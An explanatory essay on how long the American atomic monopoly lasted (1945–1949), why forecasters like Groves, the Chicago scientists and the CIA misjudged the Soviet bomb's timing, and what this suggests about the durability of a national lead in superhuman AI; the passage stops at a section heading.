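# The end of the American atomic monopoly and what it implies about how long a lead in superhuman AI could last

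## The four-year American monopoly and why it is used as a test

The American atomic monopoly was the period in which only the United States had tested an atomic bomb. It began on 16 July 1945 with the Trinity test in the New Mexico desert and ended on 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested RDS-1 in Kazakhstan. American intelligence called the Soviet bomb Joe-1, after Joseph Stalin. During those four years, American officials, generals and scientists tried to predict when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. According to the historian Michael Gordin in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, nearly all of them were wrong, and even those who had guessed about right were surprised when it happened.

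The episode is now a reference point in arguments about how long a country could stay ahead of its rivals if it built AI that outperforms the best human experts. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* includes the brief American monopoly among the cases to which experts and officials turn for lessons about superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in every intellectual field. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for guidance about AI. Politicians make the comparison too. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", an example that *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) cites in criticizing such talk.

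### Fission and the two routes to a bomb

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus. In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium bombarded with neutrons produced barium, a much lighter element. Hahn's former colleague Lise Meitner, by then a refugee in Sweden, worked out with her nephew Otto Frisch that the uranium nucleus had split into two roughly equal pieces. *The Manhattan Project* (Fehner and Gosling, 2012) explains that the pieces weigh less than the original nucleus and that the missing mass turns into energy by Einstein's formula E = mc².

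Each fission also releases neutrons, which can split other nuclei and so sustain a chain reaction. The growth of the reaction depends on k, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. At 1 it runs steadily, as in a reactor, and above 1 it grows, so that the nth generation contains kⁿ fissions for each initial one. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, puts the required scaling-up at more than 20 powers of ten. With k equal to 2, about 67 doublings are enough, since 2⁶⁷ is roughly 1.5 × 10²⁰. The designer has to assemble enough material to sustain this growth (a critical mass) and hold it together long enough for much of it to split before the explosion scatters it.

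Few substances can sustain the explosive chain reaction that an atomic bomb needs. Uranium-235 can, but it makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. More than 99 per cent is uranium-238, which cannot. The other practical choice is plutonium-239, which has to be manufactured. Uranium-235 and plutonium-239 are the fissile materials, and each has its own route to a bomb.

Most of the work in making a uranium bomb is separating uranium-235 from uranium-238. The two behave identically in chemical reactions, so engineers must exploit their difference in mass, which is three units in 238. The Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme under General Leslie Groves, did this at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. One plant pushed uranium gas through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross a little more readily. Another sent charged particles through a magnetic field, which deflects the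 lighter ones more. The weapon itself is fairly simple. A gun fires one piece of uranium-235 into another, and together they exceed the critical mass. The designers were confident enough in this mechanism to use it without a full test. OSTI's *The Trinity Test*, a US Department of Energy history, gives a further reason for not testing it: there was only enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb.

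The plutonium route starts with a reactor that runs a controlled chain reaction in natural uranium. Uranium-238 atoms absorb some of the neutrons and decay, first into neptunium and then into plutonium-239. To sustain the reaction, the reactor needs a moderator, such as graphite or heavy water, which slows the neutrons and makes them more likely to cause fission. Plutonium is a different element from uranium, so a plant can extract it chemically, but the radiation was so dangerous that the Americans ran theirs by remote control.

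This route makes the material cheaper but the bomb harder to build. Reactor plutonium contains some plutonium-240, which starts the chain reaction too early, and a gun cannot bring the pieces together fast enough to prevent a fizzle. Scientists at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory in New Mexico, turned to implosion, in which conventional explosives shaped like lenses surround a ball of plutonium and drive shock waves inwards to compress it. Trinity tested this design, and RDS-1 also used plutonium and implosion.

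### What a country needed

Ord drew a diagram of the prerequisites for an atomic bomb, joined by "and" and "or". A country needed the basic concepts of fission and the chain reaction, major political commitment, and the means to build at least one of two types of bomb. The uranium type required natural uranium, any one workable method of separation, and a gun mechanism. The plutonium type required natural uranium, a reactor using graphite or heavy water, a chemical plant, and implosion.

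A programme could work around a mistake at an "or" branch, where it had alternatives, but not at an "and", where every step was required. German scientists, for example, measured graphite incorrectly and gave up on it as a moderator, but they could still use heavy water, at least until the Allies repeatedly sabotaged the Norwegian plant that made it.

Ord also grades each prerequisite in the diagram on a four-level scale. "Easy" means that almost every major power could manage it in less than a year, and "medium" means that some of them failed or lost years over it. A "hard" step took the best people in the world about a year of concerted effort. An "extreme" step took many years of worldwide scientific inquiry or the largest industrial project ever undertaken. He could base these grades on evidence because all five major powers of the Second World War attempted the work, and they failed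 at different points.

By the spring of 1939, scientists had published research on both fission and the chain reaction. Building a bomb still required finding uranium, making fissile material, designing the weapon, and getting a government to pay for it all.

Uranium supply was a modest problem for most powers and a serious one for the Soviet Union and Japan. Before the war, industry had used uranium mainly for a yellow pigment, and hardly anyone had prospected for it. A graphite reactor needed about 50 tonnes, and in 1943 the Soviet programme had about two. A heavy-water reactor could run on one or two tonnes, but the Soviets also had very little heavy water.

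Most of the Manhattan Project's money went on producing fissile material. By Ord's breakdown, Oak Ridge accounted for 60 per cent of the cost and the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington state, for another 20 per cent. At its peak in June 1944 the project employed about 125,000 people, close to one in every thousand Americans. The Americans pursued the uranium and plutonium routes at the same time because they did not know which would work, and they finished the first bomb of each type within three days of each other.

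Los Alamos, by contrast, accounted for 4 per cent of the Manhattan Project's cost, but that share is a poor guide to how hard weapon design was. Ord distinguishes "insight", the sudden progress that a few very talented people can make, from "grind", the steady progress that money and ordinary labour can buy. The gun mechanism needed little of either. Implosion needed a great deal of insight, and Ord doubts that the Americans could have managed it in time without the experts John von Neumann, Edward Teller and George Kistiakowsky.

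Political commitment also matters, because its absence delayed the Americans by years. President Roosevelt received Albert Einstein's letter about uranium bombs in 1939, but for the next three years a poorly run committee handled the work. When Britain sent its more advanced findings, the committee's head filed them away without showing them to the scientists. The whole American effort before September 1942 cost about $15 million. The next three years cost more than a hundred times as much, which was still only about nine days of American war spending. The Soviet government had an official programme from 1939, lowered its priority when Germany invaded in 1941, and revived it in 1943 with about 20 scientists and 30 support staff.

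### The timeline and the length of the monopoly

Atomic Archive, an online collection on nuclear history, gives exact days for the first announcements of fission. The later dates are well established.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 22 December 1938 | Hahn sends Meitner the results that she and Frisch interpret as fission | Atomic Archive |
| 6 January 1939 | Hahn and Strassmann publish their results | Atomic Archive |
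| 11 February 1939 | Meitner and Frisch publish their explanation | Atomic Archive |
| 22 April 1939 | A French team reports that fission releases enough neutrons for a chain reaction | Ord |
| February 1941 | The chemist Glenn Seaborg identifies plutonium | Fehner and Gosling |
| September 1942 | Groves takes charge of the American programme | Ord |
| 2 December 1942 | Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago runs the first self-sustaining chain reaction | Fehner and Gosling |
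| 16 July 1945 | Trinity explodes with the force of 21,000 tons of TNT | OSTI |
| 6 and 9 August 1945 | American aircraft drop a uranium bomb on Hiroshima and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki | Fehner and Gosling |
| 12 August 1945 | The US government releases the Smyth Report, its official account of the project | Ord |
| 29 August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests RDS-1 | Gordin |
| 23 September 1949 | President Truman announces the Soviet explosion | Gordin |

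The United States first tested an atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union first tested one on 29 August 1949. The monopoly therefore lasted 4 years, 1 month and 13 days, or 1,505 days. This is the lag between the two countries, the time between the leader reaching a capability and the rival reaching it, measured here from first test to first test.

Other starting points give different numbers. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb 4 years and 23 days after Hiroshima, when the whole world learned that the bomb worked. Scientists everywhere heard about the discovery of fission within weeks, and the United States took about six and a half years from that discovery to build a working bomb, while the Soviet Union took a little over ten and a half.

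### Decisive strategic advantage and the window

A long lead is not necessarily a useful one. The most useful lead imaginable would be what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), calls a decisive strategic advantage. He defines this as a level "of technological and other advantages sufficient to enable" its holder "to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, *Against racing to AGI*, 2025).

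This standard is very high. The ability to destroy an enemy's cities may not meet it because, as EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out, domination may also require safety from any attack that others can make now or later. The standard also changes over time, so a technology that would have let its owner conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

Bostrom distinguished having such an advantage from using it. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014) summarizes his view that a project gains the advantage if its lead in capability over the others grows large enough, though it might still decline to act on it. How much capability a lead in time provides depends on how fast the technology improves. A project two years ahead may be only slightly better than the next one if progress is slow, while a few months could separate projects of quite different power if progress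 is very fast. In Bostrom's historical examples, the leading projects were ahead by a few months to a few years, so the 49-month lead on the bomb was long by comparison.

The window is the time during which a leader could use its advantage before a rival matches or offsets it. It can begin and end at different times from the lag. In July 1945 the United States had uranium for one bomb and several plutonium bombs on the way. If coercing a country the size of the Soviet Union required many more, the window opened some time after Trinity. A rival can close the window early without a bomb, for example by fielding an army strong enough to overrun the leader's allies. The window can also stay open after the rival's first test, because a country that has exploded one device does not yet have an arsenal. Some writers on AI describe a very short window. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*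 (2025) quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner as saying that a lead of mere months could be decisive if AI progress became explosive.

### Why this case

The American atomic monopoly is a good test of predictions about how long a technological lead will last. Most such predictions are hard to check, because there are many followers, often several leaders, and no record of what people expected beforehand. In this case there was one leader and, realistically, one rival. Gordin argues that only the Soviet Union could have mustered both the motive and the resources so soon after the war. The forecasters were predicting when another country would build a weapon that their own had already built. Their predictions are recorded, with names and dates, in congressional testimony, letters and intelligence memoranda. Historians have since been able to read declassified American files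 and, from the 1990s, many Soviet ones, so they can compare what Washington believed with what was happening in Soviet laboratories.

Gordin calls the American monopoly a "highly constrained case study" and considers predicting its end a much easier problem than predicting human-level AI. If well-informed people did badly at the easier problem, that is some reason to distrust confident answers to the harder one. But this is a single case, so a good guess about the date may have been luck, and we can't test how the date would have changed without the spies or with more uranium. Ord suggests reading the history of the bomb as another traveller's account of a nearby country, useful for its warnings but not a substitute for a map.

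Writers on the subject disagree about three things, one of which is whether anyone could have foreseen when the monopoly would end. Forecasts ranged from two years to never. Groves predicted up to twenty years and many physicists about five, and it is not obvious that those who came closest had better reasons.

Accounts also differ on what shortened the gap. Some emphasize Soviet agents inside the Manhattan Project, others the Soviet Union's own scientists and factories, and others physics published in open journals. Settling the matter would require knowing how much later RDS-1 would have come without each of these. This is difficult because the bomb had several prerequisites, and saving time on one brings the test forward only if it is on the critical path, the chain of steps that sets the finishing date. A stolen weapon design, for example, saves no time if the country is still waiting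 for plutonium to put in it.

The most contested point is whether any of this applies to AI. The critics whom Hatz surveys object that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology while AI is general-purpose, that AI is digital and hard to detect, and that private actors have a large role in developing it. Modern War Institute adds that American and British aircraft could collect radioactive traces of the Soviet test on paper filters, whereas superintelligence may leave no such definite evidence of its arrival. Hatz replies that comparing different technologies can still be instructive, if only by showing which nuclear policies would fail for AI. The answer affects whether states should race at all. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if powerful AI does not bring a decisive strategic advantage, losing the race is much less frightening, since the losers may catch up in time.

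## Two schools of forecast: twenty years or about five

To predict when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb, forecasters had to judge how hard a bomb was to make and how capable the Soviets were of making one. Gordin points out that they had only two precedents in 1945. The Americans had built a bomb in three and a half years, and the Germans had failed. General Groves thought the Soviet Union was closer to the German case and usually estimated ten to twenty years. Many of the scientists who had worked under him thought it was closer to the American one, and estimated about five years or fewer.

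### The case for a long monopoly

Groves was the one person with access to every part of the Manhattan Project, from the physics to the supply lines. In the autumn of 1945 he gave three estimates, each with conditions.

On 28 September, at a meeting in the office of the Secretary of War, he estimated that the Soviet Union would need three years to acquire the scientific knowledge if it ran the work efficiently and had German scientists to help. Solving the industrial problems would take five years of major effort, or seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace. He did not make clear whether the scientific and industrial work would overlap. On 9 October he told a committee of the House of Representatives that a country as strong as any left in the world, but with "no particular ideas", would need from 5 to 20 years, depending on how hard it tried and how far it was willing to neglect security.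 On 29 November he told a Senate committee that a Soviet programme run in complete secrecy would take 15 to 20 years, and more likely 20.

These estimates conflict less than they appear to. Groves thought a government had to choose between speed and secrecy. He forecast twenty years for a government that chose secrecy and as few as five for one that chose speed. Stalin's government ran a crash programme and also kept it secret. But the conditions Groves attached to his forecasts don't entirely excuse him. According to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*, he was already arguing for twenty years in the spring of 1945, when a group of senior officials called the Interim Committee met to discuss what to do with the bomb.

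Groves's main reason was the scale of the industry. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, describes how he consulted the companies that had built and run his plants. On 21 May 1945 he telephoned G. W. Read of DuPont, the chemical company behind the Hanford plutonium works. DuPont had once built an ammonia plant in Moscow, and Read recalled that the workers there "allowed machinery to pound itself to death". He thought the Soviets would not live long enough to build a facility like Hanford, even with the American blueprints.

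On 1 June four more executives spoke to the Interim Committee:

- Walter Carpenter, the president of DuPont, gave the Soviet Union at least four or five years to build a plant like Hanford, assuming that it already had the basic plans. His own company had needed the help of 10,000 to 15,000 others.
- James White of Tennessee Eastman, which ran the electromagnetic separation plant at Oak Ridge, doubted that the Soviets could make equipment precise enough for such a plant to work.
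- George Bucher of Westinghouse thought that with captured German technicians they might have a pilot electromagnetic plant in nine months, and a fully operational one in no less than three years.
- James Rafferty of Union Carbide said at least ten years for a gas diffusion plant. Half of that would go on developing the porous barrier, of which Oak Ridge used more than five million.

By Houghton's account, Groves grew more confident as he listened, but the testimony supported him less than he thought. A country needed only one of these plants. Carpenter estimated four or five years for the plutonium route and Bucher estimated three for electromagnetic separation, so the executives expected the fastest routes to take well under a decade. Each estimate covered a single plant and left out the time needed to find the uranium and design the weapon. According to the Department of Energy, the Interim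 Committee concluded from the meeting that the American lead in production facilities was three to ten years.

Groves took the industrial argument to the public in June 1948, in the *Saturday Evening Post*. He wrote that the Soviet Union could not have built a bomb in under ten years even if the United States had sent it a complete set of blueprints on the day Japan surrendered. The gas diffusion plant alone had required 12,000 construction drawings. The blueprints for the rest of Oak Ridge would cover about 500 acres, and the two sets together would weigh more than 230 tons. Groves also had a low opinion of Soviet engineers and scientists, and he knew the war had wrecked much of the economy that would have to support them.

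Groves could not make the rest of his case in public. In June 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill had set up the Combined Development Trust to secure uranium from outside their own territories. *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (Groves, 1945) gives the details. Groves chaired the Trust, and the two governments each provided half of its $25 million. In September 1944 they signed an agreement with Belgium to buy a large quantity of ore from the Belgian Congo immediately and, under certain conditions, to control the remaining ore there for another ten years. American forces had also just captured about 1,100 of the 1,200 tons of uranium material that Germany had taken from Belgium.

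According to Gordin, the Trust came to control 97 per cent of the world's known uranium. Groves believed that recoverable uranium was scarce and that the only fairly substantial known sources were in the Congo, northern Canada and the Colorado plateau. If he was right, a rival could have excellent physicists and complete blueprints but no uranium for a reactor. The argument assumed that few large deposits remained to be found, though there had been little prospecting.

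### The case for a short monopoly

The shorter forecasts predate the bomb. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, and James Conant, who chaired the National Defense Research Committee, wrote a paper for Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. According to the Department of Energy, they thought the Soviets could develop a bomb in three or four years. Bush suspected that Roosevelt meant to keep the weapon in Anglo-American hands after the war, and feared that this would drive the Soviet Union to extraordinary efforts to build its own. He and Conant proposed a free exchange of scientific information under an international organization with access to every country's laboratories and factories. Neither Bush nor Stimson passed the proposal on to the President.

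Seven scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago made the fullest early argument for a short lead in June 1945. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) urged the government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning. They expected other countries to start racing no later than the morning after the first demonstration, and they answered each of the main reasons for thinking that the United States could stay ahead.

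They argued that secrecy could protect the lead for at most a few years, because the basic facts were common knowledge. Soviet scientists had understood them by 1940 and had enough experience in nuclear research to retrace the American path. After the war, people who had worked on the project would scatter to colleges and research institutes, where many would keep working on related problems.

Groves was trying to corner the uranium supply at the time, but Franck and colleagues thought this would not preserve the American monopoly either. They conceded that the West controlled the largest known deposits. But the old mines of Czechoslovakia lay outside Western control, and the Soviet Union was already mining radium (which occurs in uranium ore). The Soviet Union also covered a fifth of the earth's land, and they thought the chance that it had no large reserves was far too small to base the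 nation's security on.

They did not dispute American superiority in industry, but replied that the more numerous and bigger bombs it would produce would not make the country safe from a surprise attack by an enemy with fewer. They forecast that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the existing head start and eight or ten to "draw even with us", if the United States kept working hard.

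Leo Szilard, one of the seven, gave a longer estimate in October 1945. Nine days after Groves testified, Szilard told the same House committee that it might take six years. Either he had changed his mind in four months or he was estimating the time to a different milestone.

The most careful published version was the 1946 essay "How Close Is the Danger?" by Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos. It appeared in *One World or None*, a one-dollar paperback that sold a hundred thousand copies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Revisiting One World or None* (2007). Seitz and Bethe proposed judging each country on its incentive to build a bomb, scientific talent, technological ability, starting point and access to uranium. They considered the Soviet Union, France, China, Argentina (alone or in a South American coalition), Sweden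 and Switzerland.

The Soviet Union had a clear incentive to build a bomb, given the rivalry that was forming. Many Manhattan Project physicists had met their Soviet counterparts between the wars, when quantum physics was an international pursuit, and thought them as able to solve the problem as the scientists at Los Alamos. Scientists could also argue, as Franck's committee had, that such a large country probably had uranium.

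A country starting in 1945 was in a better position than the Americans had been, because everybody now knew that a bomb could work. It could also pick one method and save the cost of the others, because the Americans had hedged with three major plants and, as Groves had told Stimson, all of them worked.

The two schools' real disagreement was over Soviet technological ability. Irving Langmuir, a Nobel prizewinner at General Electric, visited the Soviet Union in the summer of 1945 and came back impressed by its scientists and by the value the country placed on science. According to Time's *Science*, a 1946 review of *One World or None*, he thought the Russians might have a bomb in three years and scoffed at Groves's much longer figures.

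Bethe and Seitz estimated five years, counting from 1946 to 1951. According to Time's summary, almost any industrial nation could start producing bombs in about that time without stolen secrets, because there was no essential secret. Their use of a single figure for so many countries suggests that they were mainly estimating how long the work would take, and that they gave differences between countries less weight than Groves thought they deserved.

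### Forecasters who fitted neither school

Arthur Compton's forecast covered both schools, although he had directed the Chicago laboratory and might have been expected to agree with its other scientists. In May 1948 he told a reporter that the Soviets would need at least four more years, and added, "I won't be surprised if they don't get it before 1970." Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos, gave no number. In a letter of April 1948 he wrote that the Soviet Union would probably not have a bomb "for a long time to come". He called this "a bad guess" when the letter was read out at his security clearance hearing in 1954.

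In December 1945 Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a senior Republican, wrote that the Russians could work out the science in perhaps two years. By April 1946 he had raised his estimate, saying that the secret would probably last no more than five years. Houghton reports that President Truman thought the Soviets would never match the American achievement.

The armed services had a stake in the forecast. The Air Force, which would deliver the bombs, favoured an early date, while the Navy, which may have feared that the new weapon would make it obsolete, favoured a late one. Gordin notes that both could find data to support what they already believed. Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon*, which summarizes Gordin's book on the subject, reports that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the services, expected a Soviet bomb in the mid to late 1950s, and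 that the Air Force was the only institution to get the date right. This is weak evidence of good judgment, because the Air Force had reason to prefer an early date whatever the facts were.

Self-interest of this kind extended beyond the services. Groves wanted the United States to keep its lead, which looked more worthwhile if the monopoly would last a long time. Bush, Conant and many of the scientists wanted international control, which was easier to argue for if the monopoly would be short. Everyone who made a forecast had a stake in the policy it supported, though the forecasts may still have been sincere.

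### Secret access and the length of the guess

Gordin finds that people with more access to secret information tended to expect the monopoly to last longer. He attributes this mainly to what they knew about uranium. Groves knew that the Trust had cornered the known supply, but most commentators did not, and the shortage did hold the Soviet programme back. Secrecy also left each forecaster with different, incomplete information, and officials could not easily pool what they knew about the American project, let alone the Soviet one.

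The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr, another outsider, is not on Gordin's list but fits the pattern. Just after the war, he wrote in *The Atomic Issue* (republished in 2020) that good scientists and technicians in any nation could repeat the American work within eighteen months to three years. The table lists the dated forecasts with the positions of the people who made them.

| Forecaster and position | Date | Forecast | Date implied | Source |
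|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant, senior overseers of the project | September 1944 | 3 or 4 years | 1947–48 | Department of Energy |
| Franck's committee, Chicago scientists | June 1945 | 3 or 4 years after the first demonstration | 1948–49 | Franck and colleagues |
| Szilard, Chicago physicist | October 1945 | 6 years | 1951 | Gordin |
| Groves, head of the project | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years, if in complete secrecy | 1960–65 | Gordin |
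| Vandenberg, senator | December 1945 | perhaps 2 years | 1947 | Gordin |
| Langmuir, industrial chemist | 1946 | 3 years | 1949 | Time |
| Bethe and Seitz, project physicists | 1946 | 5 years | 1951 | Gordin |
| Compton, former head of the Chicago laboratory | May 1948 | at least 4 years, perhaps over 20 | 1952 to after 1970 | Gordin |
| William Laurence, reporter with inside access | November 1948 | about 4 years | 1952 | Gordin |

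Bush and Conant fit Gordin's finding poorly. According to Groves's memorandum, Bush chaired the committee that set military policy for the project, with Conant as his alternate, and Groves carried out its decisions. Both men also sat on the joint committee that appointed the members of the uranium Trust, which had existed for three months when they wrote to Stimson. They almost certainly knew about the ore, yet they still predicted three or four years. Stimson was as well placed to know as they were. In *Memorandum discussed with the President* (1945), he told Truman that no other nation could reach the American position for some years, but that the United States would almost certainly not hold it alone indefinitely.

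Profession explains some of the pattern that access does not. Gordin himself notes that physicists thought the real secret of the bomb was the physics, while engineers like Groves thought it was the factories and logistics. Bush, an engineer, and Compton and Oppenheimer, both physicists, don't fit this explanation. Compton's and Oppenheimer's guesses are also hard to compare with earlier ones, because they made them in 1948, after three years without a Soviet bomb. With only a dozen or so forecasters, the record supports at most a loose link between profession and forecast, and Groves accounts for a good deal of it.

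Forecasters with more access did not always use what they knew. In April 1945 Groves told Stimson that the Soviet government had been trying since early 1943 to obtain details of the project, partly through espionage. Gordin finds no sign that Groves allowed for this in his estimates. Forecasters knew much less about the Soviet side. Houghton's *The Principal Uncertainty* (2013) concludes that many official estimates drew only on the American and German experience and used no information from the Soviet Union. Soviet statements did not help. In November 1947, nearly two years before the Soviet test, the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, declared that the secret of the bomb had long ceased to be a secret. His government had reason to exaggerate its progress, since an American president who thought the Soviets already had a bomb might hesitate to attack.

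### Why the physicists came closer

The lower guesses were generally nearer the truth, though Gordin adds that even they were too high. That is true of the forecasts he collects from the project's scientists, but not of every forecast. Niebuhr expected a Soviet bomb too early, as did Vandenberg in his first forecast, and Bush and Conant if their three or four years ran from September 1944. Franck's committee and Langmuir were almost exactly right about the timing of the first Soviet test, which took place in August 1949.

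Gordin doubts that the physicists deserve much credit. The obstacles Groves foresaw were real, and the uranium shortage, run-down heavy industry and civilian needs slowed the Soviet programme more than anything else. But Groves had not counted on Stalin, who as a dictator could send prospectors across Central Asia, seize factories in Central and Eastern Europe and leave an impoverished population to go without, all while keeping his army mobilized. Gordin concludes that the physicists' estimate was the closest because physics was the one part of the work that state terror could not speed up.

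This explanation is not quite complete. If uranium and industry caused the worst delays, then they determined how long the bomb took, and the physics, which Soviet scientists had been working on since the middle of the war, probably did not. In that case the physicists' forecast of five years was about right partly by luck. They underestimated the industrial obstacles but also did not foresee how brutally Stalin would act to overcome them, and the two errors roughly cancelled.

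Groves did allow for forced mobilization, in September and again in October, when he set his range at 5 to 20 years according to how "all-out" the effort was. The bottom of that range pointed to October 1950, a year closer to the first Soviet test than Szilard's six years. He was wrong to treat the all-out case as the unlikely one. Franck and colleagues noted that some governments had unlimited power to move people and industrial plants, but only because such a country could disperse its cities more easily before an atomic war. They did not consider that the same power could build a bomb faster.

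Houghton attributes Groves's error to "mirror-imaging", the assumption that a rival will do things the way one would do them oneself. The blueprints argument is a good example. Those 230 tons of drawings showed what it had taken Americans to build Oak Ridge, with several methods running at once and a deadline that made money almost irrelevant, but they didn't show the minimum a rival would need.

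### What it meant to have the bomb

Many of these forecasts cannot be compared directly because the forecasters were predicting different things. A country might "have the bomb" when its scientists understood how to make one, when it had a working reactor, when it could produce fissile material, when it tested a device, when it owned a sizable stockpile, or when its aircraft could hit American cities. Gordin calls this the problem of specification, and most forecasters of the late 1940s did not say which they meant.

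The few forecasters who specified which milestone they meant show how much the choice mattered. Franck's committee gave one figure for overcoming the American head start and another, more than twice as long, for drawing level. In April 1947 the War Department's *The Effects of the Atomic Bomb on National Security* estimated that any other nation would need several years to complete one bomb and several more to build enough to matter militarily. The United States would therefore be the only country with a significant number for perhaps eight to fifteen years. Bethe and Seitz's forecast for the first Soviet bomb was compatible with the War Department's for the first Soviet arsenal, but a newspaper reader would have taken the former to mean a short monopoly and the latter a long one.

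Vagueness also let people who said "five years" in 1945 say it again in 1947 and in 1949. Gordin describes how the phrase slid from meaning five years after the work began to meaning five years from now. The CIA's 1948 forecast could be read either way. Between December 1945 and April 1946, Vandenberg's implied deadline moved, without much notice, from the end of 1947 to the spring of 1951.

Each year of mining, building and experiment leaves less work to do on a bomb, so a forecaster should normally shorten the estimate as the years pass, unless there is some sign that the work has stalled or never started. A constant forecast makes sense for an event that is equally likely every year. If the chance of a Soviet bomb had been 20 per cent every year, the average wait would always have been five years. The Americans had no agents in the Soviet Union and hardly any evidence of either progress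 or delay, and repeating the old number was easier than explaining a new one.

Physicists, a senator and a well-informed journalist all forecast four or five years, but Gordin argues that their reasons differed and sometimes conflicted, and that secrecy kept anyone from comparing those reasons. The repetition was reassuring because the forecasters seemed to have confirmed one another. Bethe and Seitz's five years from 1946 and Laurence's four from 1948 end only about a year apart, but we can learn little from that agreement unless they were counting towards the same thing.

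## Why the intelligence estimates missed, and how the forecasts scored

From 1946 the Office of Reports and Estimates at the CIA (called the Central Intelligence Group before September 1947) was the government office responsible for forecasting the Soviet bomb. It combined the findings of the State Department and the armed services into a single national estimate. Its nuclear analysts were physicists and engineers, many of them from the Manhattan Project's intelligence section. Although they had agents' reports, intercepted letters and chemical samples, their forecast was less accurate than the one Bethe and Seitz had published in 1946.

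### The estimates from 1946 to 1949

*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the estimates in order. On 31 October 1946, the office gave the Soviet atomic bomb one paragraph in a survey of Soviet weapons. The analysts expected the bomb to reach production between 1950 and 1953, and a stockpile to follow by 1956. They warned that any such forecast was "at best educated guesswork".

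On 15 December 1947, American intelligence analysts wrote that they doubted the Soviets could produce a bomb before 1953 and were almost certain the Soviets could not do so before 1951. They declined to name a probable date. By 1 July 1948 they put the earliest possible date at mid-1950 and the most probable at mid-1953. In the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), the agency's director, Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told President Truman that a bomb by mid-1950 was only "remotely possible". The State Department, the armed services and the Atomic Energy Commission agreed with the report.

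The CIA distributed the same forecast again on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested RDS-1. As Steury puts it, three years of analysis had made the projections more precise but less accurate, because the analysts' first range began in 1950 and they then moved towards its later dates.

Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee did somewhat better. In July 1948 it forecast a Soviet bomb by January 1951, which was about 16 months too late, compared with 46 months for the CIA's most probable date. It too expected a late date mainly because it thought the Soviets were short of uranium. If the British meant January 1951 as the earliest date rather than the most likely one, the two forecasts were closer than they look.

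In the summer of 1949, the US Air Force was wrong about the date of the first Soviet atomic bomb, despite its reputation for having got it right. On 13 July, its intelligence directorate issued an inter-agency estimate that reached the same conclusion as the CIA had a year before (Burr 2009). The estimate moved the earliest date later, to mid-1951, if the Soviets were using only one method of making fissile material, as they were for RDS-1.

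### The American timetable and the limit on uranium

The analysts had hoped to follow the Soviet programme through published papers, with some help from secret sources, but Soviet security made that impossible. By March 1948 the CIA's field officers were reporting that no useful scientific information was coming out of the country, so the analysts had to estimate the date of the first Soviet bomb indirectly.

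Henry Lowenhaupt, a scientist on the staff, later wrote in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* that the section had inherited its method from its engineering officers, who would work out the minimum time for a job and then judge how much longer it was likely to take.

To estimate the earliest date for a Soviet bomb, the analysts judged what stage the Soviets had reached and assumed they would continue at the American pace. On 1 June 1947 they reported that the Soviets had made too little uranium metal for anything bigger than a very small pilot reactor, like the one Fermi's team had run in Chicago in December 1942. The Americans had taken 31½ months to get from that reactor to the Trinity test. Adding that to 1 June 1947 gives mid-January 1950, which matches the analysts' "absolute lower limit" of January 1950. They later placed the start of the Soviet pilot reactor in mid- to late 1947, which moved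 the earliest date to about mid-1950.

The analysts added the other three years, from mid-1950 to mid-1953, because they expected the Soviet programme to slip, and they had much less evidence for this. Their main reason for expecting delay was the Soviet uranium supply. Geological surveys from before the war showed no rich ore in the Soviet Union. The Americans had access to ore that was at least half uranium, while Soviet ore often contained 1 or 2 per cent. The Combined Development Trust was buying up foreign supplies, and from April 1946 export controls stopped the Soviets from buying equipment such as vacuum pumps. Steury thinks the analysts' faith that the Soviets were cut off from foreign uranium and equipment probably explains why the estimates moved towards 1953. The analysts had also heard, as Hillenkoetter told Truman, that "the highest Soviet authority" was seriously disturbed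 by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947.

They believed that the shortage of good ore cancelled any advantage the Soviets might have gained from German scientists or espionage. As late as July 1950, the CIA held that spying on the Manhattan Project had not helped the Soviets at all.

Using uranium reserves this way was flawed because reserves limit how many bombs a country can eventually make, and a first bomb needs only a small part of them. In their later estimates, the analysts assumed that each ton of uranium fuel would yield 200 to 400 grams of plutonium. The Trinity bomb contained about 6 kilograms, so a similar bomb would require 15 to 30 tons of uranium. The analysts also estimated that two Hanford-type reactors would need 200 tons for their first loading. In June 1947 they already credited the Soviets with 514 tons of uranium oxide, which contains more than 400 tons of uranium.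 On these figures, the Soviets had enough ore for a first bomb, and its timing depended on how fast they could refine the ore.

Hillenkoetter's 1948 report is partly consistent with this. Geologists had persuaded the CIA that Soviet uranium reserves were larger than it had thought, so it raised its forecast for the 1955 Soviet arsenal to at most 20 bombs if the first came in 1953 and at most 50 if it came in 1950. It did not change its estimate of when the first bomb would come.

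### The calcium from Bitterfeld

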